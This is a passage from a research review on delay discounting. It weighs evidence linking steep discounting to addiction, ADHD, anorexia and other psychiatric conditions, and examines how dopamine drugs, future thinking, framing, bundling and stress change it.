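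Growing patience may still have helped both groups. The results show only that it didn't produce the difference between the two treatments. There was no untreated group, so the fall in k could also come from taking the test repeatedly. About 80% of participants were missing at each follow-up, and Haag and colleagues estimated their scores statistically.

On balance, there is better evidence that steep discounting precedes smoking than that smoking steepens discounting. Extending this to heroin or stimulants would be risky. Users of these drugs tend to differ more from controls, and few teenagers take them up, so a cohort has to be very large to include enough future users.

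### Whether both have a common cause

Studies of children whose parents have substance use disorders can show whether steep discounting runs in families affected by addiction. Across four studies, Felton and colleagues found a difference of 0.32 between these children and others (interval 0.18 to 0.46). The result would be clearest in children who had not used drugs themselves. When one of the four research groups later looked only at children who used nothing during a three-year follow-up, the initial difference between those with and without a family history was no longer significant. The children's own drug use may have been partly responsible for the difference, or the smaller group may have given the test too little power to detect it.

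In a far larger study, Sloan and colleagues analyzed the answers of 11,065 children in the ABCD Study at about age 10, when very few children have used drugs. A family history of alcohol or drug problems had almost no correlation with discounting. After adjustment for income, education and other background factors, having one parent with an alcohol problem lowered the area under the curve by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The far end of the confidence interval was about 0.06 standard deviations.

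The two results may differ because the four smaller studies looked for clinically significant disorders in the family, while Sloan and colleagues relied on one question about whether drinking had ever caused a relative problems with health, family, work or the police, which also picks up much milder cases. Many of the children also gave erratic answers, but the results were similar among those whose answers were orderly. The small studies may also have overestimated the difference. The results suggest that having a parent with a drinking problem makes little difference to a ten-year-old's patience, but that a parent's severe addiction may matter more.

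Even a clear family link could reflect either genes or circumstances. The genetic overlap between discounting and smoking, described earlier, suggests that the two share some causes. Income and schooling may also affect both discounting and addiction. Sloan and colleagues report that in their earlier study of adults with and without alcohol use disorder, education and household income explained more of the variation in discounting than the diagnosis did. Differences in income and schooling probably explain part of the gap in case-control studies, especially where researchers recruited patients from clinics and controls from universities. But adjusting for income can remove too much of the gap, because addiction can make people lose their jobs.

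### The dispute over a process common to many disorders

The addiction researcher Warren Bickel and his colleagues proposed that steep discounting is a "trans-disease process", meaning that it contributes to addiction, problem gambling and many other harmful behaviors. If they are right, a treatment that made people more patient might help with all of them.

*The problems with delay discounting* (Bailey, Romeu and Finn, 2021) argues that researchers have accepted this idea too early. Bailey and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.14 leaves about 98% of the variation in the severity of addiction unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with calling discounting a "core" process. They also object that steep discounting isn't specific to any disorder, since it appears in depression and schizophrenia as well as addiction. Finally, they argue that a person's discount rate for money predicts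 their other decisions poorly.

Correcting for measurement noise strengthens the correlation between discounting and addiction only a little. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.20, and discounting would still account for only 4% of the variation in addiction.

Discounting performs poorly as a screening test. MacKillop and colleagues found a d of 0.50 for alcohol. With a difference of that size, a cut-off halfway between the averages for patients and controls would correctly identify about 60% of patients and wrongly flag about 40% of controls. A ten-item drinking questionnaire cited by Bailey and colleagues typically identifies 86% of people with alcohol use disorder and wrongly flags 11% of others.

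Stein, MacKillop and colleagues (2022), in *Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field*, reply that the links between discounting and clinical disorders are easy to replicate, unlike many findings in psychology. They argue that modest correlations with many other measures show that discounting has many causes, not that it is unimportant. They see its presence in many disorders as an advantage, because these disorders often occur together and may share a cause. They also cite a study in which discounting predicted substance use disorder better than tests of attention, planning and inhibition did. Two of the reply's four authors, Bickel and MacKillop, are principals in the company BEAM Diagnostics. The reply discloses this and states that it creates no conflict of interest.

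*The fundamental questions left unanswered* (Bailey, Romeu and Finn, 2022), a rejoinder, accepts that the associations are reliable. It argues that discounting was only the best of several weak predictors in the prediction study, and explained about 10% of the variation in who had alcohol use disorder. It also cites a review of 97 studies in which discounting of money correlated at an average of 0.35 with discounting of other things, such as food or drugs. If each test had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation without measurement error would be about 0.5. Patience about money would then predict patience about other rewards moderately well, but not well enough to replace measuring it directly.

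The two sides disagree more about what counts as a core process than about the numbers. The evidence from addiction favors Bailey and colleagues on that point, since a core process should distinguish patients from controls much better than discounting does. But a factor with a small effect on many disorders can still matter for public health, and a weak marker could still be a useful treatment target if changing it changed behavior.

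Levitt and colleagues tested the idea of a common process more directly by measuring several disorders in the same people. Most of the disorders were associated with steeper discounting when analysed separately, but only tobacco use, cannabis use and depression were significantly associated with it when a single model included all of them. Many people have more than one of these problems, so a study that compares, say, cannabis users with healthy controls may partly be measuring the effects of smoking or depression.

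## Comparing people with ADHD and other psychiatric conditions with controls

People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by lasting inattention, restlessness and impulsive behavior, also tend to discount more steeply than people without it. In 2016, Jackson and MacKillop combined 25 comparisons covering 3,913 people and found a standardised mean difference of 0.43, somewhat smaller than for addiction. If log k varies as much as in the samples used for the addiction estimate, the typical person with ADHD has a discount rate about 2.7 times the typical control's.

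*Do ADHD Symptoms, Executive Function, and Study Strategies Predict Temporal Reward Discounting* reports that Jackson and MacKillop found similar differences between people with ADHD and controls in under-18s (0.47) and adults (0.40), and no sign that weaker results had gone unpublished. But in six of the seven adult studies, the participants came from clinics, and people with ADHD who never seek treatment may differ less from controls.

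Intelligence may account for part of the difference. *Working memory and decision making in children with ADHD* describes a review of five studies, only three of which found that children with ADHD discounted more steeply. In most of the studies, children with lower IQs discounted more steeply. One study without a significant result still estimated the difference at 0.33, so small samples probably explain some of the disagreement.

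In *Neural dysfunction during temporal discounting in paediatric Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, boys with ADHD had a higher k than healthy boys (p = 0.003). After adjustment for IQ, k no longer differed significantly between the study's three groups (p = 0.06), although the groups still differed in how much they valued money delayed by a month. Adjusting for IQ may remove part of the effect of ADHD itself, because inattention can lower a child's IQ score.

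### Real waits and hypothetical money

*ADHD and the Choice of Small Immediate Over Larger Delayed Rewards* (Marx, Hacker and colleagues, 2018) combined 37 comparisons covering 3,763 people, 53% of whom had ADHD, and analyzed two kinds of task separately. In 22 comparisons, participants chose repeatedly between a small reward after a few seconds and a larger one after a longer wait, and sat through the delay each time. The other 15 used discounting tasks, usually with hypothetical money. People with ADHD chose the small early reward more often than controls in both kinds of task. Marx and colleagues describe both differences as small to medium, which by the usual convention means a d between about 0.2 and 0.5.

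They also report that, in the tasks with real waiting, real rewards "almost doubled the odds ratio for participants with ADHD". This could refer to the odds of taking the small reward, which would mean that real rewards widened the gap between the groups, or to the odds of waiting, which would mean that they narrowed it. The second reading seems more likely, because Marx and colleagues conclude that hypothetical rewards demotivate people with ADHD and so make their choices more impulsive. *Is waiting for rewards good for you?* (Bado, Salum and colleagues, 2024) also describes the finding as a smaller difference with real rewards.

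### Steep discounting or a dislike of waiting

A child may take one point after 2 seconds instead of two points after 30 because they discount steeply. On Mazur's formula, discounting alone leads to this choice when k is above 0.038 per second, which means that a reward loses half its value in less than 26 seconds. But the child may also find waiting unpleasant and want to get it over with. The psychologist Edmund Sonuga-Barke calls this delay aversion and argues that it contributes to impulsive choices in ADHD alongside steeper discounting, as explained in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Quick Delay Questionnaire (C-QDQ)* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

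*Delay and reward choice in ADHD* describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The experiment offered these options to 360 young people with ADHD, 349 of their siblings and 112 controls, aged 6 to 17. In one condition, taking the small reward made the whole trial shorter. In the other, a pause after the small reward made both choices take equally long. Because the pause comes after the point arrives, it doesn't change the delay to the reward, so Mazur's formula predicts the same choice in both conditions. But a child who dislikes waiting should take the small reward more often when doing so shortens the trial.

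According to Chen and colleagues, the participants with ADHD took the small reward in about half of the trials when the trials were the same length, and more often when taking it saved time. Delay aversion predicts this increase, but it doesn't explain why they took the small reward so often when it saved no time. Steep discounting could explain that, and so could choosing at random without paying much attention.

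The experiment has another weakness as a test of delay aversion. In the shorter condition, taking the small reward brings the next trial sooner, so a child eager for more points might choose it without disliking the wait. Evidence on emotion avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on choices. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people with ADHD were unusually alert to signals of a coming delay, much as anxious children are to threats, and became more frustrated during long, boring tasks. Brain regions involved in emotion, including the amygdala, also responded more strongly to signals of delay.

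Delay aversion explains the results with hypothetical money less well, because participants don't have to wait out those delays. Steeper discounting is a simpler explanation of those results, although some people may dislike even the thought of a long wait. Both processes therefore probably contribute to impulsive choice in ADHD.

Asking people directly does little to separate delay aversion from delay discounting. Chen and colleagues gave 209 Chinese adults with ADHD and 93 controls a ten-item questionnaire with a separate scale for each. The adults with ADHD scored higher, but the factors underlying the two scales correlated at 0.72, an estimate that already allows for noise in the individual items. Two thirds of the ADHD group also had another disorder, most often depression, so ADHD may not be the only reason for their higher scores.

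### A large cohort in which ADHD made no difference

Bado and colleagues had 1,917 Brazilian schoolchildren, with an average age of 10, choose 15 times between one point after 2 seconds and two points after 20 seconds. The children actually waited through the delays they chose, and later exchanged their points for candy. The 213 children with ADHD waited for the larger reward on 43% of trials, and the 1,379 children with no disorder did so on 40%.

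The difference was not significant (p = 0.06) and was in the opposite direction from what Bado and colleagues had predicted. Their figures give a difference of 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.28), with the children with ADHD being more patient. This result is incompatible with their being 0.4 standard deviations less patient in this population and on this task.

Bado and colleagues followed up 1,569 of the children after three years and 1,386 after six. The children's choices at the start did not predict later psychiatric disorders, school performance, alcohol use, body mass index, early pregnancy or criminal convictions. For alcohol use and body mass index, the estimates are precise enough to rule out a correlation stronger than about 0.1. The evidence is weaker for rare outcomes, since only 35 participants had a conviction and 40 had ADHD at the last follow-up.

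Publication bias may explain part of the conflict with earlier studies. Bado and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis by Marx and colleagues found clear signs of this bias in the tasks with real waiting, where many studies had 20 or fewer participants per group. With 20 people per group, a difference is significant only if it is at least about 0.64 standard deviations. If journals mostly publish significant results, the average difference in published studies of this size will be too high.

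Most of the earlier studies also compared clinic patients with carefully selected controls in North America and Europe. Bado and colleagues found no difference, and neither did two other studies of community samples. Clinic patients probably have more severe ADHD, which would make a difference easier to find. But severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, children with more symptoms should have waited slightly less often, but caregivers' ratings of hyperactivity and inattention had a correlation of −0.001 with the children's choices.

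Bado and colleagues also suggest that children in poorer countries may prefer quick rewards whether or not they have ADHD, which would shrink the gap between the groups. This explanation doesn't fit their data well. The children without a disorder waited on 40% of trials, so the ADHD group had plenty of room to score lower, and the families' socioeconomic status barely correlated with the children's choices (0.02).

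The diagnoses seem careful, because psychiatrists reviewed detailed interviews with caregivers. Some cases may have been mild or short-lived, since 11% of the children had ADHD at the start but only 5% of those followed up did three years later. Medication such as methylphenidate doesn't explain the result, because the 106 children with ADHD who took none and had no other disorder waited slightly more often still, on 45% of trials.

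The task is probably a larger part of the explanation. The children were about 6 to 14 years old, yet waiting had a correlation of only 0.06 with age and 0.03 with IQ. Discounting of hypothetical money usually varies with both in children. Either a 20-second wait for candy measures something other than discounting of money, or 15 choices are too few to measure it well. Bado and colleagues cite a 2023 study by DeRosa and others that used a discounting task instead and found that a preference for immediate reward was associated with several psychiatric conditions, including ADHD, from childhood through adolescence. The Brazilian results are strong evidence against using short waiting tasks to identify ADHD, but much weaker evidence against a link between ADHD and discounting of money.

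### Eight other diagnoses

Amlung and colleagues (2019) combined 57 effect sizes from 43 studies in a meta-analysis of discounting in eight other psychiatric diagnoses. All the studies used money. King and Ehrlich (2019) criticized the meta-analysis in a letter. In the table, a positive g means that patients discounted more steeply than controls. The last column gives the range of the average g when one study at a time is left out.

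| Diagnosis | Effect sizes | g (95% confidence interval) | Range with one study left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 4 | 0.68 (0.37 to 0.98) | 0.55 to 0.78 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 8 | 0.60 (0.32 to 0.87) | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 12 | 0.46 (0.14 to 0.77) | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| Bulimia nervosa | 4 | 0.41 (0.17 to 0.65) | 0.31 to 0.47 |
| Major depression | 7 | 0.37 (0.14 to 0.61) | 0.29 to 0.44 |
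| Binge-eating disorder | 7 | 0.34 (0.13 to 0.56) | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 5 | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.49) | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Anorexia nervosa | 10 | −0.30 (−0.46 to −0.14) | −0.35 to −0.27 |

The order of the diagnoses is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The figure for bipolar disorder may also partly reflect a temporary state, because 108 of the 178 patients came from one study that tested them during a manic or mixed episode.

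The true difference in discounting between people with schizophrenia and controls seems to vary across studies with a standard deviation of 0.48, about as large as the average difference. If so, the true difference would be zero or in the opposite direction in roughly one study in six. In the genome study by Thorpe and colleagues, genetic variants linked to schizophrenia were associated with slightly shallower discounting, so shared genes probably don't explain why patients discount more steeply. The illness itself, its treatment or the patients' circumstances are more likely explanations.

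Smoking and drinking could also explain some of these differences. The meta-analysis excluded studies that focused on people with both an addiction and another disorder, but a few of the remaining studies included people who smoked or drank. Others didn't report substance use, so Amlung and colleagues couldn't adjust for it. The eight results also aren't fully independent. For example, one group of 61 healthy people served as controls for depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

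In January 2023, *Errors in Data Set and Effect Sizes for 1 Study* (Amlung, 2023) corrected mistakes affecting one study in the meta-analysis. These mistakes are unlikely to change the general pattern, because leaving out any single study never changes the direction of an average effect, and only the result for obsessive-compulsive disorder can lose significance. A correction could matter more than leaving the study out if it reversed a large effect.

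### Whether patience in anorexia is a trait or a state

Anorexia nervosa, in which people restrict their food until they are dangerously underweight, was the only diagnosis associated with shallower discounting (g = −0.30). The average person with anorexia discounts less steeply than about 62% of controls, at roughly half the typical control's rate. *Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field, but Bailey et al. overstate the problems* presents this as evidence of a continuum with illness at both ends, but an effect of this size doesn't put most patients at an extreme.

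King and Ehrlich objected that the meta-analysis had treated anorexia as a single condition. They suggested that shallow discounting is limited to patients who are acutely underweight and have the restricting subtype, meaning they lose weight without regular bingeing or purging. Amlung, Marsden and McCabe (2019) called this an important concern in their reply, *The Elusive Nature of Delay Discounting as a Transdiagnostic Process*. One of the anorexia studies in the meta-analysis had tested people who had recovered. But the ten effect sizes for anorexia varied little more than chance would predict, which is some evidence against large differences between subgroups.

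A later review, *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa* (Brown, Nuñez and Wierenga, 2024), supports part of the objection. It covered ten studies of acutely ill patients. Five found that patients discounted less steeply than controls did, and five found no difference. In all three studies that looked at subtypes, the difference came mainly from the restricting patients. Patients who also binged or purged discounted about as steeply as controls.

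Age may matter too, since the patients' average age was 15 or 16 in four of the five studies that found no difference. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* notes that the studies reporting shallower discounting tested patients about ten years older, and suggests that shallower discounting may be a feature of adults with the restricting subtype. If so, years of illness might make people more patient about money, or patient people might be less likely to recover and so make up a larger share of adult patients.

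The best evidence that the difference is temporary comes from *On weight and waiting* (Decker, Figner and Steinglass, 2015), which compared 59 patients (average age 25) with 39 controls. While underweight, the patients discounted less steeply than the controls. After treatment had raised their body mass index to at least 19.5, the 43 patients who retook the test no longer differed from the 31 controls who retook it. Practice at the task is an unlikely explanation, because the controls had the same practice.

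*Strengthened Default Mode Network Activation During Delay Discounting in Adolescents* (Doose, King and colleagues, 2020) reports no change in the average discount rate of 22 patients, mostly adolescents, who were retested after their body mass index had risen by at least 12%. This appears to contradict the claim above, but the same research group had earlier found no difference between adolescent patients and controls, so there was probably no abnormality to correct. Many of the patients had also regained only part of their weight.

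People who have fully recovered from anorexia seem to discount normally. Brown and colleagues found three studies of such people, and none reported a difference from controls. If greater patience were a lasting trait in people who develop anorexia, it should still have been visible after recovery. However, these studies compared different people instead of following the same people through recovery, so they can't rule out that the most patient people are the ones who stay ill.

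More recent work casts some doubt on the original difference. *Intact delay discounting but more optimal reward‐based decisions in anorexia nervosa* (Bernardoni, King and colleagues, 2026) compared 80 acutely underweight patients, mostly adolescents with the restricting subtype, with 80 controls of the same age. Participants moved a game character towards a small nearby coin or a larger distant one and waited up to about 20 seconds for it to get there. The groups did not differ in k or in the area under the curve.

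The patients chose the nearby coin slightly more often, mainly when it paid more per second. Each block had a time limit, so this was a sensible strategy and not a sign of impatience. The study had only a 60% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, and waiting seconds for a few cents may not measure the same kind of patience as choices about money weeks away. The study is therefore evidence against shallow discounting as a general feature of anorexia, but it doesn't refute Decker and colleagues' result in adults.

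Mood may be part of the explanation. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* describes a study of people with anorexia, obsessive-compulsive disorder or social anxiety, and healthy controls, in which more anxious people discounted less steeply in every group. If anxiety eases as patients regain weight, that could make their discounting steeper. *Willing to wait* links anorexia symptoms to thinking more about the future as well as to shallower discounting, so future thinking may also be part of the explanation.

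The evidence favors a temporary state over a lasting trait, but it depends heavily on the 43 adults whom Decker and colleagues retested.

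## Experiments that change how steeply people discount

Patients and controls can discount differently for many reasons, but in an experiment researchers change only one thing, such as whether a capsule contains a drug or a placebo. They either randomly assign each person to one of the two or give everyone both on different days. If patience then differs by more than chance would explain, the drug caused the difference.

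Such a result doesn't explain why people differ. Coffee makes people more alert, but naturally alert people haven't necessarily drunk more of it. Similarly, a dopamine drug could make people more patient even if patient and impatient people have the same dopamine levels.

### Blocking and activating dopamine receptors

Dopamine acts on two families of receptors, D1 and D2. An antagonist is a drug that blocks a receptor, and an agonist is one that activates it. On one theory, dopamine makes people more willing to put up with a drawback, such as a wait, to get a larger reward, so an antagonist should make them less patient. On another, dopamine makes whatever is close at hand more attractive, so an antagonist should make them more patient.

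In *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice*, Soutschek, Tobler and Schoenbaum (2023) reanalyzed an experiment in which 56 volunteers took 400 mg of amisulpride, a D2 antagonist, in one session and a placebo in another, two weeks apart. In each session, they made 20 choices between a smaller sum within 30 days and a larger one after 3 to 90 days. The average log k did not differ significantly between amisulpride (−2.07) and placebo (−2.19). If these are natural logarithms, k was about 13% higher on the drug, a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations given the spread among Garofalo and colleagues' Italian volunteers.

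An average change near zero can hide two effects that cancel out. To look for them, Soutschek and colleagues used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence moves towards one of two thresholds, one for the sooner reward and one for the later reward, and the person chooses when it reaches either. Impatience can enter this process in two ways:

- The evidence may start closer to the threshold for the sooner reward, so the person needs less persuading to take it. This is the starting bias.
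- The person may give more weight to the delay, or less to the amount, while comparing the offers. This changes the drift rate, the speed and direction in which the evidence moves.

Choices alone can't easily separate the two, but decision times help, because a head start mainly affects quick decisions.

On a scale from 0 (the sooner reward) to 1 (the later reward), the average starting point on placebo was 0.57, a slight lean towards waiting. This lean shrank as the gap between the two delays grew. Amisulpride lowered the average starting point to about 0.53 and removed most of the delay gap's influence on it. The drug also made people give about a third more weight to the difference in amount, but didn't clearly change the weight they gave to delay.

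The combined effect depends on the offers. The model predicts that amisulpride makes people more willing to wait when the later reward is much larger and comes much later, but less willing when the two offers are similar in size and delay. A study could therefore find more patience, less patience or no change, depending on which choices the researchers included.

This could explain conflicting results, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% intervals for the drug's effects barely excluded zero. A model in which delay did not affect the starting point fitted almost as well, with a misfit score of 9,481 compared with 9,478. Researchers would need to test the model's predictions in new volunteers, with offers chosen for the purpose.

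Soutschek and colleagues also applied the model to 120 volunteers who took either a placebo or 6, 15 or 30 mg of a D1 agonist. They made 54 choices between a smaller or equal sum immediately and 16 Swiss francs after up to 180 days. No dose had a significant effect on any part of the decision. But with about 30 people per group, the study would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

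Amisulpride did have a clear effect in another experiment, *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, which gave the drug and the placebo to separate groups of about 40 people. The amisulpride group chose the immediate reward less often, by about 0.58 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistic). The two studies may have found different results because they used different offers. But the separate groups may also have differed by chance before anyone took a drug, a problem that testing the same people twice avoids.

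Haloperidol, another D2 antagonist, gave a result between these two. Erfanian Abdoust, Froböse and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making*, tested 62 people on haloperidol and on placebo. Haloperidol lowered k and made choices depend less on the length of the delay, but people chose the delayed reward about 72% of the time on both haloperidol and placebo. In a second task, the same people were less willing to squeeze a handgrip hard for a larger reward on haloperidol (74% of choices) than on placebo (79%). Dopamine therefore doesn't seem to control a single willingness to put up with both delay and effort.

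### Drugs that raise dopamine, and the conflict with rats

An early experiment with 14 people found that L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, made them less patient, but a later one with 87 people found no overall effect (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2023, *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting*). The best evidence now is a trial with 76 healthy people, which was preregistered, meaning that its plan was published in advance. It found that L-DOPA slightly reduced the discount rate, making people more patient (Smith, Theis and colleagues, 2025, *Dopamine and Temporal Discounting*).

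The effect may depend on how much dopamine a person's brain already makes. *Presynaptic dopamine function measured with [18F]fluorodopa and L-DOPA effects on impulsive choice* reports brain scans of 60 of the 87 people in the earlier trial. Those with higher dopamine function discounted more steeply after taking L-DOPA, and those with lower function discounted less steeply. This would fit an inverted U, with patience greatest at a middling level of dopamine. Smith and colleagues found no sign that their measures of baseline dopamine predicted the drug's effect, but those measures were indirect and may have missed a relationship that the scans detected.

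Sarmiento and colleagues reviewed 19 drug experiments in healthy adults. In five, people chose the delayed reward more often after taking amisulpride, haloperidol, metoclopramide (another D2 antagonist), tolcapone (which slows the breakdown of dopamine) or 20 mg of amphetamine. In four, they chose the immediate reward more often after taking L-DOPA, testosterone or, in two studies, the stress hormone hydrocortisone. Many other drugs and doses had no significant effect, including diazepam, oxycodone and, in a different study, 20 mg of amphetamine. The review sorts results by whether they were significant and doesn't estimate their average size, so it doesn't distinguish studies too small to detect an effect from good evidence that there is none.

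Dopamine antagonists have the opposite effect in rats. Castrellon, Meade and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of reward discounting in healthy rats*, combined 117 effects from about 1,549 rats. D1 antagonists made discounting steeper by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.77), and D2 antagonists by 0.51 (0.32 to 0.70). Agonists had no significant effect on average. Drugs that act on the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears away released dopamine, made discounting shallower by 0.34 (0.03 to 0.65).

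The conflict over D2 antagonists has several possible explanations:

- **Dose.** Some D2 receptors sit on the neurons that release dopamine and restrain its release. A low dose may mainly block these and so raise dopamine. Castrellon and colleagues used the highest dose from each rat study, which probably blocked the receptors on the receiving neurons as well. Soutschek and colleagues think 400 mg of amisulpride is enough to do the same in people, but they can't rule out the other mechanism.
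- **Task.** Rats sit through delays of seconds, while people choose between payments days or months apart.
- **Kind of cost.** Fewer than half of the effects concerned delay. The rest concerned effort or uncertainty, and haloperidol makes people less willing to exert effort too. However, Castrellon and colleagues found no sign that the drugs' effects differed between kinds of cost, though they had few data for that comparison.
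- **Publication bias.** The results for both kinds of antagonist showed signs that weaker findings had gone unpublished, so the true effects in rats may be smaller.

Results in rats and people agree better for drugs that increase dopamine. Drugs that act on the dopamine transporter reduce discounting in rats. In people, tolcapone reduced discounting, as did L-DOPA in the largest positive trial and amphetamine in one of two studies that used the same dose.

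### Methylphenidate

Methylphenidate, a common treatment for ADHD, blocks the transporters for two chemical messengers, dopamine and noradrenaline. Koloski, Terry and colleagues (2024), in *Methylphenidate, but not citalopram, decreases impulsive choice in rats*, let 12 rats choose between a small drink of water almost at once and one three times as large after a delay. After a saline injection, the rats chose the large drink 81% of the time when the delay was 2 seconds and 13% when it was 10 seconds. The highest dose of methylphenidate raised the 10-second figure to about 39%. Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, had no effect.

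The drug may have made the rats more patient, but it may also have made them slower to change their habits. Every session began with about 65 trials at the short delay and then switched to the long one without a signal. A rat that kept choosing the large drink after the switch out of habit would have looked patient. Sessions that began with the long delay would help separate the two explanations.

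Koloski and colleagues later damaged part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, in eight of the rats. These rats then chose the large drink on 48% of the long-delay trials without any drug, and methylphenidate had no further effect. This suggests that the drug works at least partly through that region, although the damage could also have already made the rats as patient as they could become.

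It's hard to say how much of this applies to people with ADHD, who discount somewhat more steeply than controls. Koloski and colleagues cite studies in which stimulants reduced impulsive behavior in people with ADHD, but impulsive behavior also includes things like answering before a question is finished, which can improve a great deal without any change in discounting.

### Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that make dopamine gradually die, and patients take drugs to replace it, often for years. Some patients on these drugs develop impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behavior. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, cite estimates that 15% to 40% of patients have such a disorder.

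The main risk comes from dopamine agonists. Patients who take L-DOPA alone have these disorders only slightly more often than the general population, except at unusually high doses. The patients weren't randomly assigned to their drugs, but the timing is good evidence that the drugs contribute. Newly diagnosed patients who haven't taken any medication have no more of these disorders than healthy people, and stopping the agonist relieves the symptoms in roughly 40% to 80% of cases.

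A common explanation is that regions that control movement lose much of their dopamine early in the disease, while reward regions keep more of theirs. A dose large enough to restore movement may therefore overstimulate the reward regions, which would also fit an inverted U.

The drugs may do this by steepening discounting, but that is much less certain. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe studies in which patients with impulse control disorders discounted food and money more steeply than other patients, and another study that found no difference. In one study, patients with compulsive sexual behavior were willing to wait longer than other patients and healthy people for more time viewing erotic pictures. They seem to have wanted that reward more, which is different from being impatient in general.

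Medication may even make some people with Parkinson's disease more patient. Sarmiento and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with the disease discounted more steeply than healthy controls, and a study in which medicated patients made more farsighted choices than unmedicated ones. They also report that a single dose of pramipexole, the agonist that Scanferla and Djamshidian link most strongly to impulse control disorders, had no effect on healthy volunteers' discounting. Months of treatment may change the brain in ways that one dose doesn't, so we can't infer the effects of long-term treatment from single-dose experiments.

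### Imagining the future

The best-studied way to change discounting without drugs is episodic future thinking. In a typical experiment, a participant first imagines and describes an event for each of several future dates, such as a holiday in six months. A short reminder of one of these events then appears before or beside each choice about money. Control participants usually recall recent events instead, so that both groups spend time on vivid personal scenes.

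Episodic future thinking, which means imagining specific future events, usually makes people more patient. Chen, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, cite meta-analyses in which it moderately reduced discounting. Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters (2017), in *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents*, tested 44 people aged 13 to 16 and found a reduction of 0.44 standard deviations of the individual changes. Discounting usually varies more between people than these changes do, so the reduction is smaller when compared with differences between people. If the teenagers' scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.8, it was about 0.28 standard deviations on that scale.

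Thinking about the future seems to matter more than vivid imagery itself. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) found in three experiments that recalling past events didn't reliably reduce discounting. *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018) tested 160 adults and found that imagining a future event reduced discounting whether or not the event fell on the date of the payment.

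The size of the effect varies between studies. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, suggest that the control condition is partly responsible, because "recent" events have ranged from the previous day to 12 days earlier, and remembering can lead people to think ahead. Participants may also guess the purpose of the experiment. Someone who has just described next summer's holiday, and then sees a reminder of it beside an offer of money next summer, can easily work out which answer the researchers expect.

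Effects on behavior outside the task would be more convincing, and some of the best evidence comes from people who use drugs. Discounting fell in 17 of the 21 results that Chen, Wang and Fan list from smokers, drinkers, and cannabis and cocaine users. The largest study was an exception. Future thinking changed neither discounting nor demand for cigarettes among its 210 smokers.

Chen, Wang and Fan describe a field trial in which people with alcohol use disorder received two text messages a day for 14 days, reminding them to imagine events in their future. They reported their drinking and gave breath samples daily, and their drinking fell. In another study, many participants didn't keep up with the exercises.

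It's unclear whether these people used less because they had become more patient. In three of the studies on the list, demand for the drug fell without a significant change in discounting, and in a study of drinkers, discounting fell without a change in demand. Imagining the harm done by smoking reduced demand for cigarettes more than imagining ordinary events did, but in one study it made discounting steeper. Chen, Wang and Fan note that few studies have tested whether the change in patience comes first. Future thinking may reduce drug use partly by reminding people of their goals, regardless of its effect on k.

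### Framing and bundling

The wording of a choice can also change what people choose, which is called a framing effect. "$55 today or $75 in 61 days" and "$55 today and nothing in 61 days, or nothing today and $75 in 61 days" offer the same money, but the second version draws attention to what people give up by taking the $55. *Changing delay discounting*, a 2013 review, lists framing among the things that change discount rates, alongside therapy, drugs and physical states.

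Another method is reward bundling, in which one decision settles a series of choices. Suppose a person with a k of 0.02 per day can have $50 now or $75 in 30 days. The $75 is worth about $47 now, so the person takes the $50. If the decision also applies to the same offer made 30 and 60 days later, then by Mazur's formula the three smaller payments are together worth about $104 now and the three larger ones about $108, so the person waits.

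In this example, bundling changes the choice without changing k. The hyperbola is flatter at long delays, so the later pairs of payments favor waiting and outweigh the first. An exponential discounter would make the same choice with or without the bundle. Counting only patient choices can therefore overstate how much an experiment has changed the discount rate. Gray and MacKillop (2015), in *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention*, list bundling, mindfulness and magnetic or electrical brain stimulation among the methods that temporarily reduce discounting.

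### Stress and other temporary states

The meta-analysis by Forbes and colleagues found no significant effect of stress on discounting. It combined 14 effects from 11 studies in which researchers put people under stress, for example by making them hold a hand in ice-cold water or give a speech to a critical audience, and tested their discounting within two hours. On average, discounting was 0.18 standard deviations steeper under stress than in a control condition. The confidence interval ran from 0.57 steeper to 0.20 shallower, so a moderate effect remains possible. The kind of stress, the participants' sex and whether the money was real made no clear difference.

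An earlier meta-analysis from 2014 found a moderate to large effect of stress. Forbes and colleagues point out that only a minority of its studies created stress in an experiment. Many compared people who reported more or less stress in their lives, and those people may also differ in income, health or other ways.

In the two hydrocortisone studies that Sarmiento and colleagues reviewed, people became less patient 15 minutes after taking the hormone, but the effect was gone by 185 minutes. Stress raises the body's own level of the same hormone, so a study that tests people an hour after stress could miss a brief effect.

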